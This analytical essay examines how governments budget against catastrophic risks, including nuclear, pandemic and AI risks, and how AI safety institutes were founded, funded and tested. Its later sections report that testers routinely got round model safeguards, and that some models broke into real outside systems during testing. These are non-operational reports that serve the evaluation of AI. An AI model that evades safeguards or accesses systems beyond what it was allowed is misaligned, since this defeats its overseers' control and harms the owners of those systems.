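Failures with a shared cause are the weak point. If one fault or flood could disable all the generators in 1 case out of 100, the sequence above would be ten times as likely. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out most of the plant's emergency power.

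Regulators can also compare the estimates with the operating record. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is higher than the American benchmark, but it is based on only three accidents, one of which involved a Soviet design that no American regulator would have licensed. Still, this is far more evidence than anyone has about the risk of nuclear terrorism.

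### How courts move the bar

An agency with a convincing cost-benefit analysis can still lose in court, because judges apply the law Congress wrote. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, reasoning that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe. The Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980. The lead opinion held that the agency first had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk. As examples, it gave a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water, which clearly would not be significant, and a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes, which might well be.

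The ruling required stronger evidence for rules protecting workers, but not scientific certainty. The justices allowed the agency to lean towards overprotection if reputable science supported its assumptions. In 1987 the agency issued the same limit again, this time with estimates of how many workers would otherwise die. It could make those estimates because researchers had studied workers exposed to benzene, but a regulator trying to prevent the first disaster of its kind has no such group to study.

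Courts have pushed financial regulators in the same direction. Sunstein cites a 2011 decision against the Securities and Exchange Commission as a sign that judges want a high degree of quantification. That is hard to provide for a rule meant to make another financial crisis less likely.

In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), by contrast, the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tell its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radioactivity. Environmental groups objected that nobody could be sure of this. The court unanimously upheld the commission, which had acknowledged the uncertainty, judged the risk small and balanced the assumption with pessimistic ones elsewhere in its analysis. The justices added that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

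The two cases arose under different laws. The benzene case was about when an agency may impose a safety limit, while the law in *Baltimore Gas* required only that the commission consider and disclose environmental effects. But in both cases, uncertainty counted against the people seeking protection, the reverse of what the precautionary principle would recommend. The commission's assumption also concerned a repository that did not exist. More than 40 years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for used fuel from its power plants, so no one has been able to check the assumption.

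## Setting a budget when the probability of catastrophe is disputed

Break-even analysis gives the probability at which a measure repays its cost, but someone still has to judge whether the real probability is higher. Informed people disagree widely about this for the largest catastrophes, and they disagree even more about advanced AI than about nuclear war. One researcher puts the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis leads to nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.02% to 0.5%, a 25-fold range.

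In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can set a budget even when the probability of catastrophe is disputed. Many advocates of catastrophe prevention are longtermists, who care especially about humanity's long-run future and often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in it. Many voters do not share this concern, and taking it literally would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley therefore use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they claim supports far more spending than current levels, even counting only people alive today.

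### A $400 billion package

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the chance of one in the next century they use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over the century, this risk is 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying that way in the next ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

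The proposed package would cost about $320 billion over ten years. About $176 billion would go to vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic defences that the Biden administration had requested, and $122 billion to a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. Another $10 billion would go to reducing nuclear risk, and $10 billion to AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion.

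They assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. The expected number of American lives saved is then

0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500

after some rounding down. At $7 million per life, these are worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays the whole cost now and gets the whole benefit in ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces this to

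$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Around 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit is $517 billion if only they are counted.

### Which inputs matter

The $7 million figure is the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation used in 2021 for the value of a statistical life. Its main figure was $11.8 million. American agencies mostly estimate these values from wages, by measuring how much more employers pay for dangerous work, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay for a little more safety. Both methods are based on small risks, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. The package would cut each American's risk of death by about 1 in 18,000 a year, so the calculation stays within the methods' usual range.

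The package passes at any value above about $4.3 million per life, and it would also pass at any discount rate up to 12%. The margin is thinner when the benefit is valued per year of healthy life, a measure used in medicine. At $100,000 per year the benefit is $412 billion, but at the older American figure of $50,000, which Shulman and Thornley consider outdated, the package as a whole would fail.

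The assumed reduction in risk matters much more:

| Reduction in risk this decade | Benefit at $7 million per life and 7% | Benefit ÷ cost | Benefit ÷ cost at $11.8 million and 3% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 points | $65 billion | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 points | $323 billion | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.062 points | $400 billion | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 points | $646 billion | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 | 20 |

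On the cautious assumptions, the result reverses if the package reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. To defend their figure of 0.1, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the available evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the figure means but gives no evidence that it is right. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail.

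Ord's 17% only makes the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points believable, because that is about a twentieth of 1.85%. The benefit calculation does not use the 17%. If the true risk were ten times lower, the package would have to remove about a third of that risk to break even, which is a lot to expect.

Pandemic defences take about $300 billion of the $320 billion package, but on Ord's figures engineered pandemics account for only about 0.3 percentage points of the decade's risk. The defences would have to remove around 15% of that to pay for themselves. A better argument for them does not depend on Ord's figures. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Spending $32 billion a year is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8%. Shulman and Thornley think this would be easy. That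 is also a judgement, but it concerns a hazard that has already occurred.

The $10 billion for AI safety would break even if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of averting a catastrophe this decade. Even if Ord's estimate of AI risk is a hundred times too high, the money would only have to remove 15% of the actual risk. This is a low threshold, but the arithmetic doesn't establish that AI safety spending meets it, because a badly chosen programme could remove no risk or even add some.

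### Whether 1.6 is enough

A government would usually want more than $1.60 back for each dollar it spends. Money and officials' attention are limited, other health and safety programmes may return several times their cost, and public projects often cost more than planned. The cost of NASA's asteroid telescope roughly doubled between the 2017 estimate and the final commitment. If the cost of the $320 billion package also doubled, its benefits would barely cover it.

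Shulman and Thornley reply that the ratio of 1.6 is deliberately pessimistic. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. Combined with the standard value of a statistical life and a 3% discount rate, this gives a ratio of 20. The standard value and the discount rate alone raise the ratio from 1.6 to 4, which would satisfy many officials. The rest of the increase comes from the larger risk reduction, which is a guess, like the figure it replaces.

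Another objection is that a package can be worth its total cost even if some of its measures are not. Suppose half of the $400 billion produced benefits of $546 billion and the other half only $100 billion. The package would still return $646 billion, but the government should buy only the first half. The authors answer that each measure would plausibly pass a cost-benefit test by itself on less cautious assumptions. They may be right, but they do not estimate the measures separately, and a finance ministry would need those estimates to decide how much to spend on each.

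The case is also weaker for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and values a statistical life at around £2 million. If it paid for the whole package alone, it would get back roughly 12 cents per dollar at the same discount rate. Most of the benefit would go to people abroad. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost, which would make even a $1 trillion programme worthwhile for each of them. Every government would still be tempted to let the others pay.

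### Budgets as large as a tenth of the economy

Economists who model AI risk alone have arrived at much larger sums. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount, but if a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

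In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or more than $4 trillion a year in the United States. In simplified form, some spending is worthwhile if

e × T × W > 1

Here e is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5), T is the number of years (10), and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP (0.6). Their product is 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, W falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so the best budget is zero.

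Both risk levels have serious defenders. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In an earlier survey of this kind, small differences in wording had changed the answers implausibly. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from zero to 2% and the other inputs over a wide range. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the simulations gave a budget of zero.

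The zero budgets depend partly on how the model relates spending to risk reduction. In the model, spending the first 1% of a year's GDP, nearly $300 billion, removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. If a few billion dollars of well-chosen research could do as much, some spending would be worthwhile even at a risk of 0.1%. Nobody has measured e, so the model is more useful for showing which disagreements matter than for setting a budget.

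Growiec and Prettner (2025) found in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner who put the risk from AI at about 1% would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The 10% figure is for eliminating the risk completely, which no one can currently offer.

### Losses without a limit

These models set a limit on how bad the catastrophe can be. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) examines what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody can set that limit.

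The expected loss from catastrophes depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 billion, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it 20 times less likely. The $1 billion loss adds $100 million to the expected loss, the $10 billion loss adds $50 million, the next adds $25 million, and the total never exceeds $200 million. If each tenfold increase makes the loss only ten times less likely, every step adds another $100 million and the total has no limit. Economists call a distribution "fat-tailed" when the probability of extreme events falls this slowly, though by Weitzman's definition some fat-tailed distributions still have a finite average.

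Weitzman argued that catastrophes tend to have fat tails because people have too little experience of extreme events to rule them out. From 22 climate studies, he made what he called "unbelievably crude" estimates of a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance that it would do so by more than 20°C. Economists also usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to poorer people, and in their standard formulas its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together these assumptions produce what he called the dismal theorem, in which the expected loss is infinite and society should give up almost all its income to make the catastrophe slightly less likely.

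In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He also objected that treating the loss of everything as infinitely bad leads to the absurd conclusion that society should pay nearly all it has to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. People accept some risk of their own death when they cross roads or take dangerous jobs for money. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that his practical conclusions did not depend on the particular mathematics.

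The infinity is easy to remove by limiting the loss, as Weitzman himself did, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole. But the amount worth spending then depends on the limit. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. At that cost, removing a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is worth $60 billion, and if the true cost is 100 times higher, it is worth $6 trillion. Shulman and Thornley avoid much of this problem by counting only American deaths, at a price that agencies already use.

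Even with a limit, a tiny probability of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. Posner's example was a suggestion by some scientists that particle accelerators might create a "strangelet", a clump of matter that would destroy the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone could justify banning the accelerators. One answer is to trust a calculation less when its claimed benefit is huge and its inputs are very uncertain. A claim that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely to contain a mistake than a claim that it will save ten.

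### When passing the test is not enough

Suppose governments could agree on the probabilities. They still should not necessarily pay to avert every catastrophe whose prevention passes a cost-benefit test, as Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed with a simple example. Two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Society's welfare is

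−(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later)

so a number closer to zero is better, and losses hurt more when people are already poor.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Avert neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert either catastrophe alone, so each project is worth its 35% cost when judged separately. But the best choice is to avert only one, because paying for it leaves people poorer, and they would then give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the 35% it would cost.

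Choosing the best project and then moving down the list can also go wrong. In an example with three catastrophes, averting the worst is the best single project, but the best policy is to avert only the other two.

Martin and Pindyck also tried rough numbers for seven real hazards, each costing 1% to 4% of consumption to eliminate. Each was worth eliminating when considered alone. With moderate aversion to risk, the best policy was to avert five and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, it was to avert the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They stress that the numbers are speculative, so how the best policy changes with risk aversion is more informative than which hazards it includes.

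This problem arises only when the projects, alone or together, take a large share of the economy. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.1% of American GDP a year, far too little to make people noticeably poorer, so governments can judge it by the ordinary test. A government that spent 15.8% of GDP on AI risk, as in Jones's main case, would have to reconsider how much it could afford to spend on reducing the risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons.

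### Acting without a probability

Some people would rather set policy without estimating probabilities, and the best-known way to do this is the precautionary principle, which is common in environmental law. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions reverse the burden of proof, so whoever wants to do something risky must show it is safe.

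The Rio version of the precautionary principle is hard to dispute, and it fits well with cost-benefit analysis because it covers only cost-effective measures. For the same reason, a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend. The stronger versions require more precaution, but they can cause great harm when the threat turns out not to exist.

Acting earlier and on less evidence makes a government less likely to miss a real threat but more likely to attack an imaginary one, and the action can create new dangers. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) gives the invasion of Iraq as an example. The Bush administration argued that it could not wait for proof that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and that Saddam Hussein had to show that he had none. Investigators later found no stockpiles. Stern and Wiener wanted governments to compare all the risks a measure would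 reduce or increase, and noted that the White House already reviewed health and environmental rules this way but not security policy.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, adds that precaution can often support opposite policies. For example, research on dangerous pathogens might help prevent the next pandemic, but it might also cause it. If there were a 0.001% chance that trials of a heart drug had missed a serious long-term harm, a strict rule such as "choose the policy with the least bad worst case" would forbid the drug even if it would save thousands of lives. The rule also cannot choose between policies if all of them leave some chance of a pandemic.

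Some argue that nobody can assign a meaningful probability under deep uncertainty. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war, or the price of copper 20 years later. John Kay and Mervyn King, also economists, apply this to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and subjection to robots. They think that assigning probabilities to these is misleading, and that people can discuss them only through stories.

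Phillips-Robins answers that officials cannot avoid making an implicit estimate, because doing nothing is also a choice. Someone who says nobody can know the chance of an attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but takes the subway anyway, is treating the chance as small. Decision theorists similarly argue that a person whose choices do not fit any consistent set of probabilities can end up accepting a series of bets that is sure to lose money.

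This argument proves less than Phillips-Robins suggests. Under the cautious assumptions, a government that rejects the $400 billion package is acting as if the package would cut the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, or as if the money would do more good elsewhere. That does not commit the government to any particular number, or show that it has evidence for one. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that a political scientist could produce a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Kay and King are right to warn against false precision, but officials still need numbers, preferably ranges and break-even points, because a finance minister cannot use a story about how a pandemic might start to decide whether to spend $3 billion or $30 billion.

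### Keeping the numbers and adding reasons

Phillips-Robins proposes that agencies estimate, as far as they can, the costs and benefits of reducing catastrophic risks, and explain in writing why a policy makes sense. He wanted OMB to add this advice to Circular A-4. Agencies would also report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with experts' estimates, the uncertainty around them and proposals for reducing the risk. They could not ignore a risk just because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.

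The written case is meant to catch results that depend on multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss. An official who wanted to ban particle accelerators would have to explain how a strangelet could form and why physicists should take the idea seriously. Having to give reasons also makes officials consult experts and lets Congress and the public challenge the assumptions.

Written reasons can mislead too. The case for invading Iraq was detailed and persuaded many people, but its central claim was false. The reasons need to include claims that somebody can check, preferably before most of the money is spent. For the wastewater network, officials could state how early it should detect a new pathogen, try it in a few cities, and stop if it regularly missed outbreaks that hospitals had already found. The trial would show whether the network detects outbreaks, but officials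 would still have to guess how much early detection reduces the risk of a global catastrophe.

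## The evidence governments cited when they founded AI safety institutes

In 2023, governments began to found AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The institutes were meant partly to supply missing evidence. Britain published the fullest case for founding one, but gave no probability of catastrophe and no estimate of how much harm its institute would prevent.

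### Britain's money came before its safety case

On 24 April 2023, British ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learn from huge amounts of data and can do many tasks. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers justified the spending mainly by economic growth and competition with other countries. They cited predictions that such AI could raise world GDP by 7% over a decade and triple Britain's productivity growth rate. The money would fund AI infrastructure and the purchase of AI for public services. Safety mattered to ministers mostly because businesses and the public would not use systems they did not trust.

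The taskforce's purpose changed within months. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned about the race to build superhuman AI, to lead it. In the announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak still mentioned growth first but added that the country owed it to future generations to develop AI safely. On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. It told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk.

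By late October ministers were describing the same £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided. That description was generous, because the taskforce was also responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI industry. The science department kept those responsibilities when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November.

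### The risk papers before Bletchley

The UK government published its evidence on AI risk a week before it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The day after publication, Sunak (2023) announced the institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He relied heavily on expert warnings, including a statement in which hundreds of AI experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He acknowledged that some experts think AI will never cause extinction, but argued that leaders had to act because so many of the people developing AI were worried.

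The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war conveys how bad the harm could be, but it is not evidence that the harm is likely. Pandemics have killed millions of people and nuclear weapons exist, whereas nobody had seen an AI system escape human control.

Officials were more cautious about the experts than Sunak was. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The paper noted that many of those who expected human-level AI to arrive soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies attract investment by making their models seem powerful. This is a good reason to discount some of the warnings, but not all of them. Signatories of the extinction statement included academics with no AI company to promote, and companies that tell governments their products might cause human extinction also invite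 regulation.

The evidence from existing models was stronger but concerned smaller harms. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, reported that simple tricks could get models to ignore their safeguards. In one experiment, people could tell news articles written by a 2020 model from human ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In another, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one side, and their opinions moved towards that side. But AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions without supervision, still failed at most tasks and often got stuck in loops.

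AI models could explain how to obtain dangerous materials for biological weapons, but officials admitted that no study had compared people using AI with people who had only a web search. Nobody could therefore tell how much danger the models added. Researchers can make this comparison with a randomized trial, in which they give some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do on a harmless laboratory task.

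Governments relied less on forecasts. The discussion paper cited a 55-million-fold rise over a decade in the computing power used to train AI. It also cited surveys in which the typical researcher gave human-level AI a better than 10% chance by 2035, and noted criticism of those surveys. The experts whom the Government Office for Science consulted gave dates for human-level AI from 2025 to 2070, or never. The office called numerical forecasting a limited tool and wrote five scenarios for 2030 instead. It deliberately left out largely benign scenarios, so the set was useful for testing policies but not for estimating how likely trouble was.

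A third paper covered only the period to 2025. Its key points, reproduced in Job Market Monitor's *AI Capabilities and Risks in UK* (2023), ranked digital harms such as cyber-attacks, fraud and scams highest for both likelihood and impact. The government's papers therefore supported concern about fairly ordinary crime much more strongly than concern about extinction.

For the largest risks, officials cited the lack of evidence as a reason for more research. The Government Office for Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, though it reported that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. The discussion paper concluded that the risks needed more research "regardless of likelihood". Sunak also gave this uncertainty as a reason not to regulate yet, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand.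 Expert warnings seem to have put AI risk on the prime minister's agenda, but the lack of evidence had the most influence on what he funded.

### What other governments said

The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named the United States and Singapore among the institute's partners. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that, according to the UK government, committed them to building a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks. Several then founded their own institutes, with different priorities.

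| Founder | Date | Funding or home | Reason with most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | £100 million for the earlier taskforce | Expert warnings and lack of evidence |
| United States | November 2023 | Up to $10 million for 2024 | Fast-growing capabilities, national security and leadership |
| European Union | January 2024 | Part of the European Commission | Enforcing a new law |
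| Japan | February 2024 | Part of a state IT agency | Shared international standards |
| Singapore | May 2024 | A university centre with S$50 million from 2022 | Trust in digital technology |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Lack of evidence, within a plan for competitiveness |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state research institute | Helping Korean companies compete |

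In the United States, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security as risks of AI, but gave no probabilities for them. It argued that the country had to lead because AI was advancing so quickly. The order also required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced the American institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards. In its 2024 strategy, the institute justified its work more by the lack of evidence, arguing that safety depended on a science of testing that was still immature. The institute's first dedicated funding was less than a tenth of what Britain had announced.

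Canada promised its institute C$50 million, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package, most of which was for computing power for Canadian researchers and companies. Singapore gave the role to a centre it had already funded to research trustworthy digital technology, so most of the original case for funding it was unrelated to catastrophe. South Korean officials stressed that their institute was meant to support companies rather than regulate them.

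The EU's AI Office is the exception because it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can seek fines. Its founders therefore had to justify a burden on companies as well as a research budget, which brings in a separate dispute over how much evidence regulation needs.

### When ignorance is a good reason to spend

Not knowing how large a danger is can be a sound reason to pay for research, even when the evidence is too weak to justify acting on the danger. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a new kind of AI model would cause £100 billion of damage, and a rule costing £10 billion would prevent it. The rule would avoid £5 billion of damage on average, so it fails a cost-benefit test. But a perfect test would tell the government whether it needed the rule. The value of that test is

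p × (L − C) = 0.05 × (£100 billion − £10 billion) = £4.5 billion

where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the damage and C is the cost of the rule. A government could therefore reasonably spend hundreds of millions on testing while refusing to impose the rule.

Real tests miss some dangers and raise false alarms. If a test detects a share d of real dangers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless models, and the government imposes the rule whenever the alarm sounds, the test is worth

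p × d × (L − C) − (1 − p) × f × C

With d at 50% and f at 10%, this is £2.25 billion minus £0.95 billion, or £1.3 billion. If the false alarm rate, f, rises to 25%, the total is slightly negative, and the government would do better to ignore the test. Like an asteroid survey, even a perfectly accurate test is worth nothing if nobody would act on the result.

The case for research therefore depends on likelihood, contrary to the discussion paper's conclusion. If the chance of danger in this example were 1% instead of 5%, a test with 10% false alarms would no longer be worth acting on. If it were 1 in 10,000, even a perfect test would be worth only £9 million. Being unable to rule out a danger is not enough to justify research, because many far-fetched dangers are impossible to rule out entirely. Britain had better reasons in 2023. Models were improving quickly, their safeguards were easy to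 defeat, and many independent scientists were worried.

The discussion paper also argued for government testing on the grounds that companies do not bear all the harm their products might cause, so they may spend too little on finding it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) added that outsiders could not verify the companies' own tests, and that only governments had the secret knowledge needed to test for some national security threats.

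### How anyone would know it was working

The British institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test models, do research and share information, but it would not regulate, declare any model safe or decide whether a company could release one. Ministers hoped the tests would serve as an early warning system, but cautioned that they might miss things a model could do.

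The founding statement set no targets. In it, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until 2030, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement" for the money. Meeting that condition depends on whether the problem persists, not on whether the institute helps, so an institute that had achieved nothing could still meet it if AI became more dangerous.

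Ministers included no cost-benefit analysis in the founding statement. No business case for the institute seems to be public either, though one may exist, since departments normally prepare one for spending on this scale. Ministers could easily have given a break-even figure. At £60 million a year, roughly the level now planned, and £2 million per statistical life, the institute would have to save an average of 30 lives a year to break even. If its only benefit were a lower chance of a catastrophe that killed half the British population, it would have to reduce that chance by a little under one in a million each year. That reduction looks small, but as with Shulman and Thornley's AI spending, we cannot tell from the arithmetic whether the institute achieves it.

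The institute could have measured "surprise" by recording its forecast of what each major model could do before release, then publishing a score afterwards. If its forecasts were no better than those of outside researchers, it would be failing at its main task.

Instead, the official measures resemble the Nunn-Lugar scorecard. DSIT, the science department that runs the institute, reported in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and employed over 100 technical staff. The department's only indicator for this area of work is the share of adults who have recently met potentially harmful content online, which would hardly change if the institute closed. DSIT also paid about £64,000 for an outside review of the institute's methods of assessing risk.

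### The objections in 2023

Critics argued that the summit and the institute concentrated on speculative dangers. The government partly conceded this in its papers, which called loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". In *AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations*, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research group, judged the summit's concerns well supported by evidence and science. The paper's references included OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4. That evidence was good for misuse and unreliable safeguards, but much thinner for loss of control.

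Critics also complained that focusing on future catastrophe would draw attention away from harms already happening, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit. More than 100 unions, campaign groups and academics wrote to Sunak that the summit was marginalising the people AI affected most. US Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar point in London that week, suggesting that when a faulty algorithm cuts off a pensioner's health care, the harm is existential for that person.

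The Government Office for Science largely agreed, writing that it would be inefficient to neglect clear near-term risks in favour of unpredictable future ones, and that work on today's problems was good preparation for some later ones. The new institute also listed bias, manipulation and effects on democracy among the first subjects it would test. This was a fair reply in 2023, but it weakened when the institute dropped part of that work.

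The objection about industry influence was harder to answer. The institute relied on companies to let it test their models voluntarily, and it planned to borrow some of their staff. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of the leading companies had still not given it access to their models before release. Supporters replied that the alternative was to let companies do what Sunak had called marking their own homework. Access has improved since then, and DSIT now reports agreements with the major developers. But companies can still refuse the institute access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them.

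### New names, narrower purposes

Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change around the Munich Security Conference, and the new focus on national security was more explicit. Kyle said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its technical work probably changed less than the new name suggests, because cyber-attacks and weapons had been priorities from the start. A DSIT contract notice for £5 million of research support, issued under the new name, still gave the mission as minimising surprise. A later job advert, *Head of Finance and Business Services AISI*, describes the aim as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems".

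The American change was sharper. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also took on assessing foreign AI and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies. Competition with other countries had been a secondary reason for the institute in 2023 and was now a central one.

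That September the centre published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The results are useful, but the centre has a mandate to promote American AI and is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, so other laboratories should repeat the tests.

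### What the tests have found

The British institute has since filled some of the gaps in evidence that officials admitted to in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The institute's testers defeated the safeguards of every model they tried. But experts needed more than seven hours to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, compared with about ten minutes for a model released six months earlier.

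The AI Security Institute has also measured how quickly freely downloadable models catch up with the best closed ones at hacking. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months, and for two recent Chinese models it was four to seven months. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, so officials can use the gap to estimate how long they have to prepare once a dangerous ability appears in a closed one.

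Some of the institute's work supplies trial evidence. For a study in *Science*, its researchers and their colleagues randomly assigned nearly 77,000 people to different conversations with AI models about politics, then compared how much their opinions changed. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study is a component test, since it measures whether a conversation changes opinions in an experiment rather than whether AI could swing an election.

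All these results describe the hazard, and there is less evidence that testing has reduced it. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in one of its agents that, combined with another attack, could have let an intruder take over a user's session. The company fixed them within one business day. It also credited the British institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards. These are documented cases of government tests changing what a developer did, although OpenAI's own staff might have found the flaws later and the company had an interest in looking cooperative. Such fixes cost little compared with a £10 billion rule, so the tests behind them can raise many false alarms and still be worth running.

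DSIT's research budget for the four years from 2026–27 includes £240 million for the British institute. The government announced another £120 million on 24 October (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If that covers the same four years, the yearly average rises from £60 million to £90 million.

As in April 2023, the Treasury's stated reason was partly economic: the country would gain from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats. But the evidence had changed. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, some of which included the models breaking into real outside systems. In 2023 officials had described agents that got stuck in loops, so the case for studying autonomous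 AI is much stronger now than when they first made it.

The old worry about industry influence has also grown. The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab is separate from the institute, but the government will rely on gifts from companies whose products it tests. That month, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. The institute still has no power to stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests.

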